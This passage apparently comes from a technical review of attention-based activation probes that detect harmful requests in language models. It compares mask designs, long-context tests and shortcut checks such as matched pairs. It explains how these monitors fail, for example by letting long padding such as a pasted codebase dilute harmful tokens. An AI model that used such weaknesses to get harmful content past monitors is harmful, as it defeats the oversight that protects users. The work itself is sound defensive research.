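| ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

The probes rank in the same order in every row, and the differences between them are largest when the test data come from a different source than the training data. This is the most consistent result in favour of learned attention on harmful content.

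Scoring attention learns which layers to use as well as which tokens, so it isn't clear how much of its gain over pooling comes from choosing tokens. Meyoyan and Del Corro pass each attention score through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a prompt of 100 tokens, one token can get at most about 7% of the weight. The probe therefore can't concentrate on a single token as an ordinary attention probe can, and the learned layer weights may have contributed much of the improvement.

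Multi-head self-attention might well also do better just because it has more parameters. On Llama-3.2-3B, it adds about 35 million, compared with 100,000 for scoring attention and 3,000 for pooling. Meyoyan and Del Corro suggest that the improvement comes mainly from where the probe reads and not from its size, but they didn't compare probes of equal size. They also searched about 100 settings per dataset, and the self-attention probe had more settings to vary than the others.

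### Finding the harmful part of a long session

Alfano and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison for developers who want to know where in a conversation the harm occurs. They trained six architectures on the same chunk labels and tuned them equally. The test set has 6,282 conversations, with 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless chunks. Most of the conversations are sessions in which a model uses tools over many steps.

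Their fixed-query probe has one head, while the two self-attention probes have eight. All six architectures first compress the hidden state with a small nonlinear layer, so the fixed-query probe differs from the plain 2d + 1 design. It has roughly 330,000 parameters and the best recurrent probe has about 350,000, so size hardly explains the difference between them.

Two of the probes are purely recurrent. One uses a minGRU, and the other uses Mamba-2, a more elaborate design. The MLP probe has no memory. In the table, the "5% setting" is a threshold chosen for each probe so that it flags at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data.

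| Probe | Partial AUROC, chunks | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | Partial AUROC, whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (minGRU) | 0.884 | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.950 |
| Recurrent (Mamba-2) | 0.878 | 93.3% | 12.1% | 0.947 |
| Windowed self-attention with a minGRU memory | 0.875 | 94.2% | 13.2% | 0.949 |
| Causal self-attention | 0.871 | 95.5% | 16.0% | 0.951 |
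| MLP | 0.835 | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.939 |
| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.930 |

The fixed-query probe was clearly the worst of the six at locating harm. The standard errors are between 0.006 and 0.008, so the gap between it and the MLP probe is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of test conversations. The top four probes are too close together to rank with confidence. Even the fixed-query probe, at 0.786, was about level with the best of three general-purpose text monitors, at 0.781.

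The differences are much smaller for whole sessions, where the probe only has to detect harm somewhere in the session. The fixed-query probe is 0.098 behind the minGRU probe on chunks but only 0.020 on sessions. At the 5% setting, the fixed-query probe caught 93.0% of harmful sessions and the minGRU probe caught 94.1%. A developer who sends flagged sessions to a reviewer would lose little by using the simpler fixed-query probe.

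Of the three probes that Alfano and colleagues tested most widely, the minGRU probe was best at locating harm, followed by the MLP probe and then the fixed-query probe. The order was the same whether they trained on automated attacks alone or on a mixture with real traffic, and whichever of the two they tested on. The gap between the MLP and fixed-query probes ranged from 0.02 to 0.08.

On isolated requests, the fixed-query probe did as well as the others. Alfano and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless security questions from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. The partial AUROC was 0.873 for the fixed-query probe, 0.867 for the minGRU probe and 0.866 for the MLP probe, and these differences are smaller than the standard errors. All three text monitors scored slightly higher, at 0.877 to 0.893.

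Every architecture trained for four epochs in the main comparison, but the fixed-query probe reached its best validation score only at epoch six in the experiment on training-set size. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, so the small gaps could change with a different seed. A language model supplied all the chunk labels. None of these weaknesses seems likely to explain a gap of 0.10, but together they could account for part of it. The study doesn't include a plain linear probe, so we can't tell whether fixed-query attention does better or worse than one on this task.

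### Why the fixed-query probe may locate harm badly

One possible cause is that a causal average changes too slowly. Alfano and colleagues didn't test this directly, so it is an inference from the results and the formula.

Suppose a session has ten chunks of equal length and only the fifth is harmful. Tokens in the harmful chunk have a value of 3 and all others have a value of −1. The harmful tokens' attention scores are also 2 points higher. At the end of the fifth chunk, the causal probe's score is 1.60, so with a threshold of 1 it correctly raises an alarm. The model then refuses and moves on to harmless work, but the probe's score stays above 1 until partway through the ninth chunk, so it flags four harmless chunks as well as the harmful one. An MLP probe with the same token values would drop to −1 as soon as the harmful chunk ended.

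Training a better q doesn't easily solve this. The refusal's tokens would need higher attention scores than the harmful chunk's tokens to replace them in the average. The next harmful chunk would then need higher scores than the refusal, and so on. A fixed query also can't give recent tokens more weight unless the hidden states carry usable information about position.

The more successful designs can avoid this problem. A recurrent probe can learn to overwrite its memory when the model refuses, and in the causal self-attention probe, a token in the refusal can give little weight to the earlier harmful chunk.

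The false alarms fit the explanation that scores stay high after real harm. The minGRU probe flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks in harmful sessions and 0.80% of those in harmless sessions. Its overall rate was 10.8%, which implies that about half of all harmless chunks are in harmful sessions. At the same 5% setting, the fixed-query probe flagged 16.7% of all harmless chunks but only 6.0% of harmless sessions. Unless the harmless sessions it flagged were unusually long, it must have flagged about 28% to 34% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions. The same calculation gives 12% to 18% for the MLP probe. However, the judge may also have missed harm in some of the flagged chunks in harmful sessions.

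The results on isolated requests, which have no earlier conversation to affect the average, also suggest that earlier conversation hurts the fixed-query probe. Its partial AUROC was 0.798 for requests within sessions and 0.873 for isolated ones, while the minGRU probe's fell from 0.909 to 0.867. The two sets contain different requests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a general weakness in recognising harmful requests would have lowered the fixed-query probe's score on both.

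A single head or too little training could also have contributed. A researcher could separate these causes by adding decay or a sliding window to the same one-head probe, training it for the same number of epochs and checking whether chunk detection improves. If it does, changing the fixed-query probe's mask is more important than changing its architecture.

### Single-head and multi-head results

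| Attention design | Study | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, with position bias | EleutherAI | Mixed against the mean probe on one group of datasets, better on the other | Mostly not about harm |
| One head | McKenzie and colleagues | Narrowly best on development data, slightly behind the softmax probe on test data | Detects high stakes, not harm; few borderline cases |
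| One head | Guan and colleagues | AUROC of 0.965, against 0.982 for the mean probe; lower recall than the rolling probe during generation | One training epoch, against 200 for the mean probe |
| One head, after a small nonlinear layer | Alfano and colleagues | Last of six at locating harm, close behind on whole sessions, level on isolated requests | Possibly too few epochs |
| One query per layer, across all layers | Meyoyan and Del Corro | F1 from 2 to 11 points above pooling | Also learns layer weights; tanh limits the token weights |
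| Eight heads, with position bias | EleutherAI | Mostly better than the mean probe | Not clearly better than the last-token probe on the other group of datasets |
| Ten heads, after an MLP | Kramár and colleagues | Median AUROC of 0.98, against 0.95 for logistic regression | Can't separate the effects of the heads and the MLP |
| Eight-head causal self-attention | Alfano and colleagues | Partial AUROC of 0.871 on chunks, against 0.786 for one fixed query | Differs in more than the number of heads |
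| Multi-head self-attention, across all layers | Meyoyan and Del Corro | F1 from 3 to 8 points above scoring attention | About 350 times as many parameters |

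## Testing masks on long inputs and long conversations

A mask that works well on a 500-token prompt can fail on a code repository or a day-long conversation. An average score over a mixed test set may not reveal this, so developers need a test specifically for length.

### The same request at the start, middle and end

The test needs short harmful requests that the probe catches when they appear alone, and long harmless texts. The developer inserts each request separately at the start, middle and end of a long text, then runs the language model over each version and over the long text alone. The request is the same in every version, so any difference in score between versions must come from the text around it.

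Suppose 10 of a text's 10,000 tokens are harmful. As in the dilution example, harmful tokens have a value of 3, the others have a value of −1, and the harmful tokens' attention scores are 4.6 points higher.

| Scoring rule | Request at start | Request in middle | Request at end | Harmless text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, final score | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 | −1 |
| Causal, highest score reached | 3.00 | −0.34 | −0.64 | −1 |
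| Ten-token window, rolling maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −1 |
| Decay with a half-life of 100 tokens, highest score reached | 3.00 | 2.51 | 2.51 | −1 |

At a threshold of 1, the whole-text mask misses the request at every position, and the causal mask catches it only at the start. If every request in a test set came at the start, the causal mask would therefore appear to miss none.

In practice, the surrounding text changes the request's hidden states as well as diluting their effect on the score. A ten-token window helps separate the two effects because its score depends only on the ten hidden states inside it. If the window's score for the request falls as the text grows, the model is representing the request differently, and changing the mask won't fix that. If only the whole-text score falls, the cause is dilution.

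In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) built a test of this kind for text monitors. They inserted harmful and harmless samples into Wikipedia text at five positions, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. For each sample they made one version with random Wikipedia passages and one with passages on a related subject. They also made a control in which copies of the harmful sample filled the whole length, so the text grew without diluting the harm. The whole test would work equally well for a probe.

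The harmless texts need to be numerous. A probe that flags none of 300 could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%.

### Gemini probes on texts of up to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short texts, then tested them on texts close to Gemini's limit of 1,040,000 tokens. To make long harmless texts, they added the contents of related GitHub repositories before or after ordinary coding requests. These texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 candidate attacks because the same requests appeared in the training data.

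They set every threshold using short texts. All the attention and highest-value probes in the table have ten heads unless it gives another number.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over the whole text | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% | 8.63% |
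| Attention over the whole text | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, rolling maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention over the whole text, trained on long texts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Highest token value per head, trained that way | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest token value per head, trained as whole-text attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
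| Highest token value per head, 20 heads, trained that way | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |

Whole-text attention and windowed attention differ by 1.4 percentage points on short attacks and by 85 on long attacks. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which whole-text attention missed 203 and windowed attention missed 7.

Comparing the two linear probes shows how much of the failure comes from averaging. Kramár and colleagues trained both as mean probes and changed only how the token scores were combined after training. The probe missed nearly every long attack with a mean, but only 1.7% of them with a moving average and a maximum. A linear probe must therefore still have been able to detect the harmful tokens from their hidden states, even among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

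Training on long texts fixed whole-text attention, so the mask isn't bad in itself. Probably q learned to give harmful tokens the much higher attention scores that long texts require. But windowed attention is the better choice for most developers, because it did about as well using only short texts, while the probe trained on long texts took 22 times as much compute to train. Seven misses out of 231 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%, so the study can't show that the probe trained on long texts catches more.

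A lower threshold probably wouldn't fix whole-text attention. It flagged none of the 812 long harmless texts, so the threshold could be lowered somewhat. But in a text of a million tokens, the ten harmful tokens in the example above would raise the score by only 0.004, and ordinary differences between harmless texts are likely larger than that.

The study combines the results for all three positions, so readers choosing a mask can't tell from it whether a request just before the last repository was harder to detect than one at the start.

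### How the weighted error hides missed attacks

Kramár and colleagues summarise each probe's performance with a weighted average of its error rates on nine kinds of test text:

weighted error = (sum of w_i × error rate i) / (sum of w_i)

They weight false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on hard negatives at 2. They accept some missed attacks to avoid interrupting ordinary users, because harmful requests are rare.

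The published test errors don't fit those weights, though. With a weight of 5 for missed attacks, the windowed probe's error would be about 4.2%, not 2.64%. A weight of 2 reproduces the published figures for all the probes in the table, to within rounding.

With that weight, missing every long attack adds only 1.8 percentage points to the weighted error, as much as flagging 4% of long harmless texts. This is how whole-text attention got a lower weighted error than a probe that missed 0.4% of long attacks. A developer choosing between them on that number alone would deploy a probe that an attacker could defeat by pasting in a codebase. Setting a separate requirement for long attacks is much safer.

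In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fifth of the original weight on missed attacks. The windowed probe then missed 10.0% of long attacks and flagged 0.4% of long harmless texts. Whole-text attention missed 92.2% of the attacks and again flagged no harmless texts. Changing the weight shifted the balance between misses and false alarms, but the windowed mask was still the one that worked on long texts.

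### False alarms from hard maxima

Taking the highest token value removes dilution completely but causes many false alarms. The three variants in the table flagged between 7.8% and 82.1% of long harmless texts.

How a probe is trained strongly affects how often it flags long harmless texts. Under whole-text attention, a harmless token can keep a high value as long as q gives it little weight. A hard maximum ignores q, so those high values count, which would explain why the probe trained with attention flagged 44.0% of long harmless texts. Training on windows avoids most of this problem because each token shares a window with only nine others. When Kramár and colleagues trained on windows and then used the highest token value from each head, the probe flagged 1.8%.

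With hard maxima, going from 10 to 20 heads raised the false-alarm rate from 7.8% to 82.1% for the probe trained on maxima, and from 1.8% to 6.5% for the probe trained on windows. Each extra head adds another maximum to the score, and each maximum tends to grow with the text. With the rolling maximum of window averages, the rate was 1.2% with 10 heads and 1.0% with 20. Results for the hard-maximum probes varied a lot between seeds, so the 82.1% may partly reflect an unlucky seed.

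Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search started from an attention probe, and the score included errors on long texts. Both designs they kept for comparison also move away from averaging by taking maxima over tokens. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless texts.

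### Applying the results to a single head

These attention probes all have at least ten heads and an MLP before the attention, so their results are only indirect evidence about a basic single-head probe.

The argument is fairly strong for missed attacks. Dilution affects each head separately, whether its input comes from an MLP or straight from the hidden state. With ten heads, one might happen to give harmful tokens unusually high attention scores and partly compensate for the rest, but a single-head probe has no other heads to compensate. In a ten-token window, each token competes with only nine others, however many heads there are. The linear probes, which have no heads or MLP, also failed when they averaged over the whole input and recovered when they averaged over a short window.

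False alarms are harder to predict. Each head's maximum can grow as the text gets longer, and a single-head probe has only one, which should reduce false alarms. But without an MLP, a token's value can't depend on nonlinear combinations of features, so more harmless tokens may get high values. The 1.2% false-positive rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for a plain single-head probe.

A simple, direct test would be to train a probe with only q, v and b on short texts, then use it to score the same hidden states from long texts with a whole-text mask and with a sliding-window mask.

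### How long the window should be

Kramár and colleagues use a window of 10 tokens, Cunningham and colleagues average over 16, and McKenzie and colleagues use 40 in their rolling probe. A simple calculation shows why a window can be too short or too long.

Suppose a harmful passage has 16 tokens whose values average 4 points higher than those of harmless tokens. Each token's value varies independently with a standard deviation of 4, and the probe takes a plain average over each window.

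| Window length | Rise caused by the harmful passage | Standard deviation of a window's average | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Scores from a short window are noisy, so harmless text often scores as high as the harmful passage. A long window gives less noisy scores but includes many harmless tokens. The passage stands out most when the window is the same length as the passage.

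In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar values, so averaging removes less noise than the table suggests. An attention-weighted window loses less signal when it is too long. If the harmful tokens' attention scores are 2 points higher, the rise in a 64-token window is 2.8 points, compared with 1 point with equal weights. The learned query is therefore most useful when harmful passages vary in length and no single window fits them all.

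The best averaging length also depends on the probe's design and training. Alfano and colleagues tried averaging the final scores over one token or four, and no averaging worked better on validation data for four of their six designs, including fixed-query attention. A loss that penalises the highest score in every harmless chunk already discourages isolated spikes, so averaging may help less. It makes sense to try several averaging lengths in the insertion test, using harmful passages as short and as long as those the probe will meet.

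### Harm that develops over a conversation

In conversations, unlike padded documents, the harm may emerge gradually. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on synthetic conversations that began with innocent or ambiguous security questions and became openly malicious over several turns. They also tested them on similar conversations that never became malicious.

Windowed attention missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks, compared with 35.9% for whole-text attention. But it flagged more of the harmless conversations, 11.5% compared with 3.3%. Those rates are consistent with seven and two false alarms in a set of only 61 conversations. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, and more might have helped both probes.

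A short window may work here only because each attack eventually becomes explicit. The test provides little evidence about cases like the neighbour and the lock, where no single message is openly harmful. To test such cases, a developer would need pairs of messages that are harmless separately but harmful together, with different amounts of conversation between them.

### False alarms in long coding sessions

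Alfano and colleagues tested for false alarms on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' interactions with coding agents. The longest session had 1.02 million tokens, beyond the training limit of 221,184.

With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, fixed-query attention flagged 52 of the coding sessions (1.62%), the MLP probe 21 (0.65%) and the recurrent probe 18 (0.56%). All three rates are far below 5%, probably because the validation sessions were harder. With thresholds meant to flag 1%, the same probes flagged two, one and three sessions respectively, so the fixed-query probe's disadvantage appeared only at the 5% setting.

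Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the recurrent probe flagged a smaller share than either the MLP probe or fixed-query attention. But the evidence on length is limited. Alfano and colleagues divided the sessions into six groups by length, and the smallest had 339 sessions, so a 1% false-positive rate in that group means three or four flagged sessions.

Fixed-query attention did worse than the recurrent probe in the longest sessions, which is a little surprising because a causal average should become steadier as tokens accumulate. One possible explanation is that a few harmless tokens with very high attention scores can still dominate the average, however many others there are, but the study didn't test this.

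Detection also got worse later in conversations. In 2,145 synthetic sessions, the partial AUROC for individual chunks fell as the number of preceding tokens rose, for both probes and text monitors. The recurrent probe stayed ahead throughout. Only 29 sessions had chunks with 128,000 tokens before them. Later chunks may also have been harder to classify, and inserting the same request at different points would control for this.

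A session-level test can also hide late alarms. The recurrent probe's first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, during it in 56% and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the other 6%. A late alarm is still useful to someone reviewing finished sessions, but it may be as bad as a miss for a system that has to stop the model.

### Attention with decay

Attention with decay is a possible compromise between a hard window and a causal average. Alfano and colleagues list the probe in OpenAI's *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (Makelov et al., November 2026) as an MLP followed by fixed-query attention with decay, trained on labels for whole turns.

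In the 10,000-token example, decay with a half-life of 100 tokens caught the request in all three positions, but only because q gave the harmful tokens higher attention scores. If their attention scores were the same as the rest, the score for a request in the middle or at the end would peak at −0.73, while a ten-token window would still reach 3. Decay is therefore riskier when a probe trained on short texts has learned a weak q, but it can respond to evidence spread over a few hundred tokens while storing very little.

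Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Alfano and colleagues tested attention with decay on long texts. The closest result comes from the linear probe with an exponential moving average, which flagged 13.5% of long harmless texts. But that average has a very short memory, so it behaved much more like a hard maximum than a decay over 100 tokens would.

### Text monitors also miss harm in long texts

Kramár and colleagues tested text monitors on the same data as the probes. The monitors were three Gemini models given a fixed prompt for detecting cyberattack requests.

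| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The smallest model, Flash Lite, missed more than half of the long attacks. The two larger models did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones, but the two sets contain different requests, so length may not be the reason. The windowed probe missed fewer long attacks than any of the text monitors, but it gave somewhat more false alarms.

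Smaller specialised monitors can fail at much shorter lengths. Chen and colleagues tested 15 versions, and average recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768. WildGuard's recall fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while that of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, the most robust, fell from 83.7% to 68.9%. When copies of the harmful text filled the whole input, average recall fell by only 18 points, so dilution caused most of the drop. Dilution was still milder than in a mean probe. In the six monitors whose attention they measured, the harmful text's share fell by a factor of three to five as the input became 128 times longer.

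Much stronger models have the problem too. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, all since superseded, on records of coding agents' actions. The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity were added to the beginning of the record. This looks much worse than the Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro results at a similar length. The tasks may explain the difference, because a request for an attack stands out among source files, whereas a dangerous command can look much like the thousands of harmless commands before it.

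Repeating the monitor's instructions at intervals in the record partly solved the problem. Chen and colleagues instead split the text into chunks and had the monitor check each one, which is the text-monitor equivalent of a sliding window. But a monitor reading one chunk has no access to the text before it, while the hidden states in a probe's window can still carry information from earlier in the conversation.

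## Checking whether the probe detects harm or only the topic

A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 may be detecting harm, or only something that correlates with harm in the test data. A probe can learn any feature that separates harmful from harmless texts in its training data, however trivial. Every prompt in AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while almost none in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, does. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that final punctuation alone separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed it before training any probes.

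Vocabulary is a more common shortcut. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across 14 public safety datasets. On half of those datasets, a probe needed only 32 labelled examples to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

Probes can also respond to the phrasing of a request. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of test prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them, the probes flagged at most 17%, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

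The last shortcut is recognising which dataset a text comes from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts and trained a classifier to name the source of each text from the language model's hidden state. It was right 89% of the time, and 96.6% when it used sparse-autoencoder features. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a probe that recognises one of those can label its texts correctly without detecting harm.

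### Hard negatives

The easiest check is to run the probe on harmless texts that look harmful. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 such prompts, including questions about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts, while the probes in Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) flagged at most 1.2%. The two studies used different layers, pooling rules and thresholds, so it isn't clear which choice made the difference.

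A good score on XSTest is weak evidence that a probe detects harm rather than topic, because many XSTest prompts only use alarming words about harmless subjects. Harmless questions about a dangerous subject, such as those a malware analyst asks, are harder for a probe to handle. Schwarz's probes did very badly on questions of this kind, as the next check shows. A cybersecurity probe therefore needs hard negatives from cybersecurity.

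Training on hard negatives doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect harm and not only the topic. As He and colleagues point out, Cunningham and colleagues trained on plenty of harmless text from the relevant sciences, but false alarms on biology questions persisted, which He and colleagues blame on training losses that let a few tokens decide the score.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, in nearly the same words. In one of Wu and Wei's pairs, the harmful request is about how people get cash out of an account "they do not own", and the harmless one is about an account "they jointly own". A probe that detects only the topic of bank withdrawals will give both requests about the same score.

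Schwarz tested probes on 450 such pairs, with 70 of them as the main test. Instead of using attention, the probes take the highest value of each hidden-state entry across all tokens in the request. They then take the dot product of the resulting vector with a fixed direction, the average harmful vector minus the average harmless one. Schwarz computed this direction for each of five language models from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts.

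On a broad test of AdvBench against XSTest, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model. On the 70 pairs, it was between 0.70 and 0.86. Classifiers that used only words or character strings fell much further, from about 0.98 to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is barely better than guessing. The probes therefore got some information about harm from the hidden states beyond the vocabulary, but far less than the broad test suggested.

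Classifiers can learn to detect harm rather than only the topic. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, AUROC rose to at least 0.98 on all three models tested. These classifiers also reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. The original problem probably came largely from the training data, since a probe can separate AdvBench from Alpaca mostly by topic.

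However, matched pairs can also contain shortcuts. A word-based classifier trained on Schwarz's pairs scored 0.955 on pairs it had not seen, so the harmful and harmless versions must still differ in their typical wording. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz alone labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as having the same form of request.

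Wu and Wei tried to prevent this while Claude was writing their roughly 520,000 pairs. A program counted the words that appeared on only one side of a pair, and later pairs had to use those words on the other side. This helped only partly. In the finished set, there were 13,896 more pairs with "never" only in the harmful request than pairs with it only in the harmless one, and a round of rewriting roughly halved that excess. Anyone building matched pairs should train a word-count classifier on them before trusting a probe's results on them.

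In their results on matched pairs, probes trained on a few dozen examples performed close to chance and improved gradually as the number of labels grew. This suggests that a harm probe already excellent after 32 examples may be relying on a shortcut, and the developer should check for one.

### Harm types held out of training

A probe that has learned what harm is should detect types of harm missing from its training data. To test this, the developer trains the probe on all types but one, tests it on the missing type, and repeats this for each type. Each type often comes from its own dataset, so the test should also leave out whole datasets.

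Fomin held out each dataset in turn. A linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUROC of 0.912 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Across four language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify datasets all failed to close the gap.

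Shortcuts account for only part of that drop. Some datasets contain a kind of attack that the others barely cover, such as instructions hidden in a tool's output, and a probe can reasonably do worse on attacks it wasn't trained on. Either way, ordinary cross-validation overstates how well the probe will handle new material.

Other studies disagree about how bad the problem is. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on another, HarmBench. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out texts from the training sources, but they caught at most 31% of the HarmBench requests, and in one case none. Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench and got an average AUROC of 0.96 when separating HarmBench from Alpaca.

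This may be partly because Wang and colleagues counted decisions at a fixed threshold, while AUROC measures only ranking. If every score on the new dataset is lower, the ranking can stay almost perfect while the old threshold misses nearly every harmful example. The probes also differed in training data, layers and pooling.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 for probes that detect harmful requests, measured on an outside dataset, compared with 0.61 for a word-based classifier. Vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the probes' performance.

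The choice of harmless texts matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer's readout had generalised well to new harmful datasets, but Schwarz's adaptation of it failed on matched pairs. Leaving fraud out of the training data and then comparing fraud requests with recipes would mostly test whether the probe recognises the topic. The harmless texts should instead be legitimate questions about fraud.

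Unfamiliar wording is also a problem. Kramár and colleagues used jailbreaks only for testing, and they concede that their work doesn't fully solve the problem. Their techniques also barely reduced the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Thresholds carried over unchanged

A deployed probe has to use a threshold that the developer chose beforehand. The final check is therefore to choose a threshold on one dataset and apply it unchanged to the hard negatives, matched pairs and held-out harm types.

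Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests, then applied it to the 70 pairs and to XSTest.

| Language model | AUROC on the pairs | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Harmless twins blocked, of 70 | XSTest prompts blocked, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
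| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The probes caught nearly every harmful request, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless twins. On Llama, the probe blocked all 140 requests except one harmless twin. In effect, it was detecting dangerous subjects, though the XSTest column did not show this.

Yet the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. A probe can rank pairs well and still have no usable threshold. For example, a harmful request about malware might score 9 and its twin 7, while a harmful request about fraud scores 5 and its twin 3. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the fraud request also blocks the harmless question about malware.

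Choosing a new threshold didn't solve the problem. Schwarz picked thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, and the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts missed many harmful requests instead. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small MLP blocked at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

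Better training data seems to help more than a different classifier. Schwarz also fitted two readouts on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories, including many harmless ones. With thresholds fixed in advance, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the twins. On the other sets of pairs, recall fell as low as 56%. One of the two readouts amounts to a mean-pooled linear probe, which is an attention probe with q set to zero. But the pooling and the prompt format changed along with the training data, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

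None of these readouts learns which tokens to weight, so the percentages don't apply directly to a single-head attention probe. The probe might do better by weighting words that state what the user wants to do. But if its training data never contain two requests on the same subject with different labels, the loss doesn't require it to use those words.

### There is no single harm direction

Llorente-Saguer's measurements make it hard to defend the view that v is the language model's own representation of harm. The study compared two ways of turning the same chat-formatted request into one vector, in four models of about a billion parameters or fewer. One takes the highest value of each hidden-state entry across the request's tokens, as in Schwarz's probes, and the other uses only the last token of the formatted prompt.

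At the same layer, the two harm directions were 73 degrees apart on average. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart, so these two have little in common, yet both had average AUROCs of 0.99. The fitting method affected the direction much less. Across 12 models, two methods with the same pooling gave directions only 9 degrees apart.

Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the hidden states and fitted new probes. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for last-token probes but changed by at most 0.02 for probes that took the maximum over tokens.

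The phrase "the harm direction" is therefore misleading, because which direction works well depends on the pooling rule. In an attention probe, q is part of that rule, so training finds a v that suits that particular q and mask. Two probes trained from different seeds could have quite different values of v and almost the same AUROC.

A vector of maximum values combines entries from different tokens, so it isn't the hidden state of any real token. Some of the angle between the directions may come from this mixing rather than from two separate representations of harm. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the directions reflect one underlying feature or two.

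Researchers use a last-token direction built the same way to control whether a model refuses, so a probe that gives most of its weight to the end of the prompt may partly be detecting that the model is about to refuse. It would then be least reliable on the harmful requests that the model is going to answer, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch. The direction based on maximum values seems safer, because it worked equally well in models whose refusal mechanism had been removed.

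The best token to probe also depends on the data. In Fomin's tests with HarmBench held out, accuracy was 65% at the last token of the formatted prompt and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On another dataset, llmail, the accuracies were 29% and 71%, respectively. An attention probe could in principle learn to use both positions, which is a decent argument for using one instead of a last-token probe.

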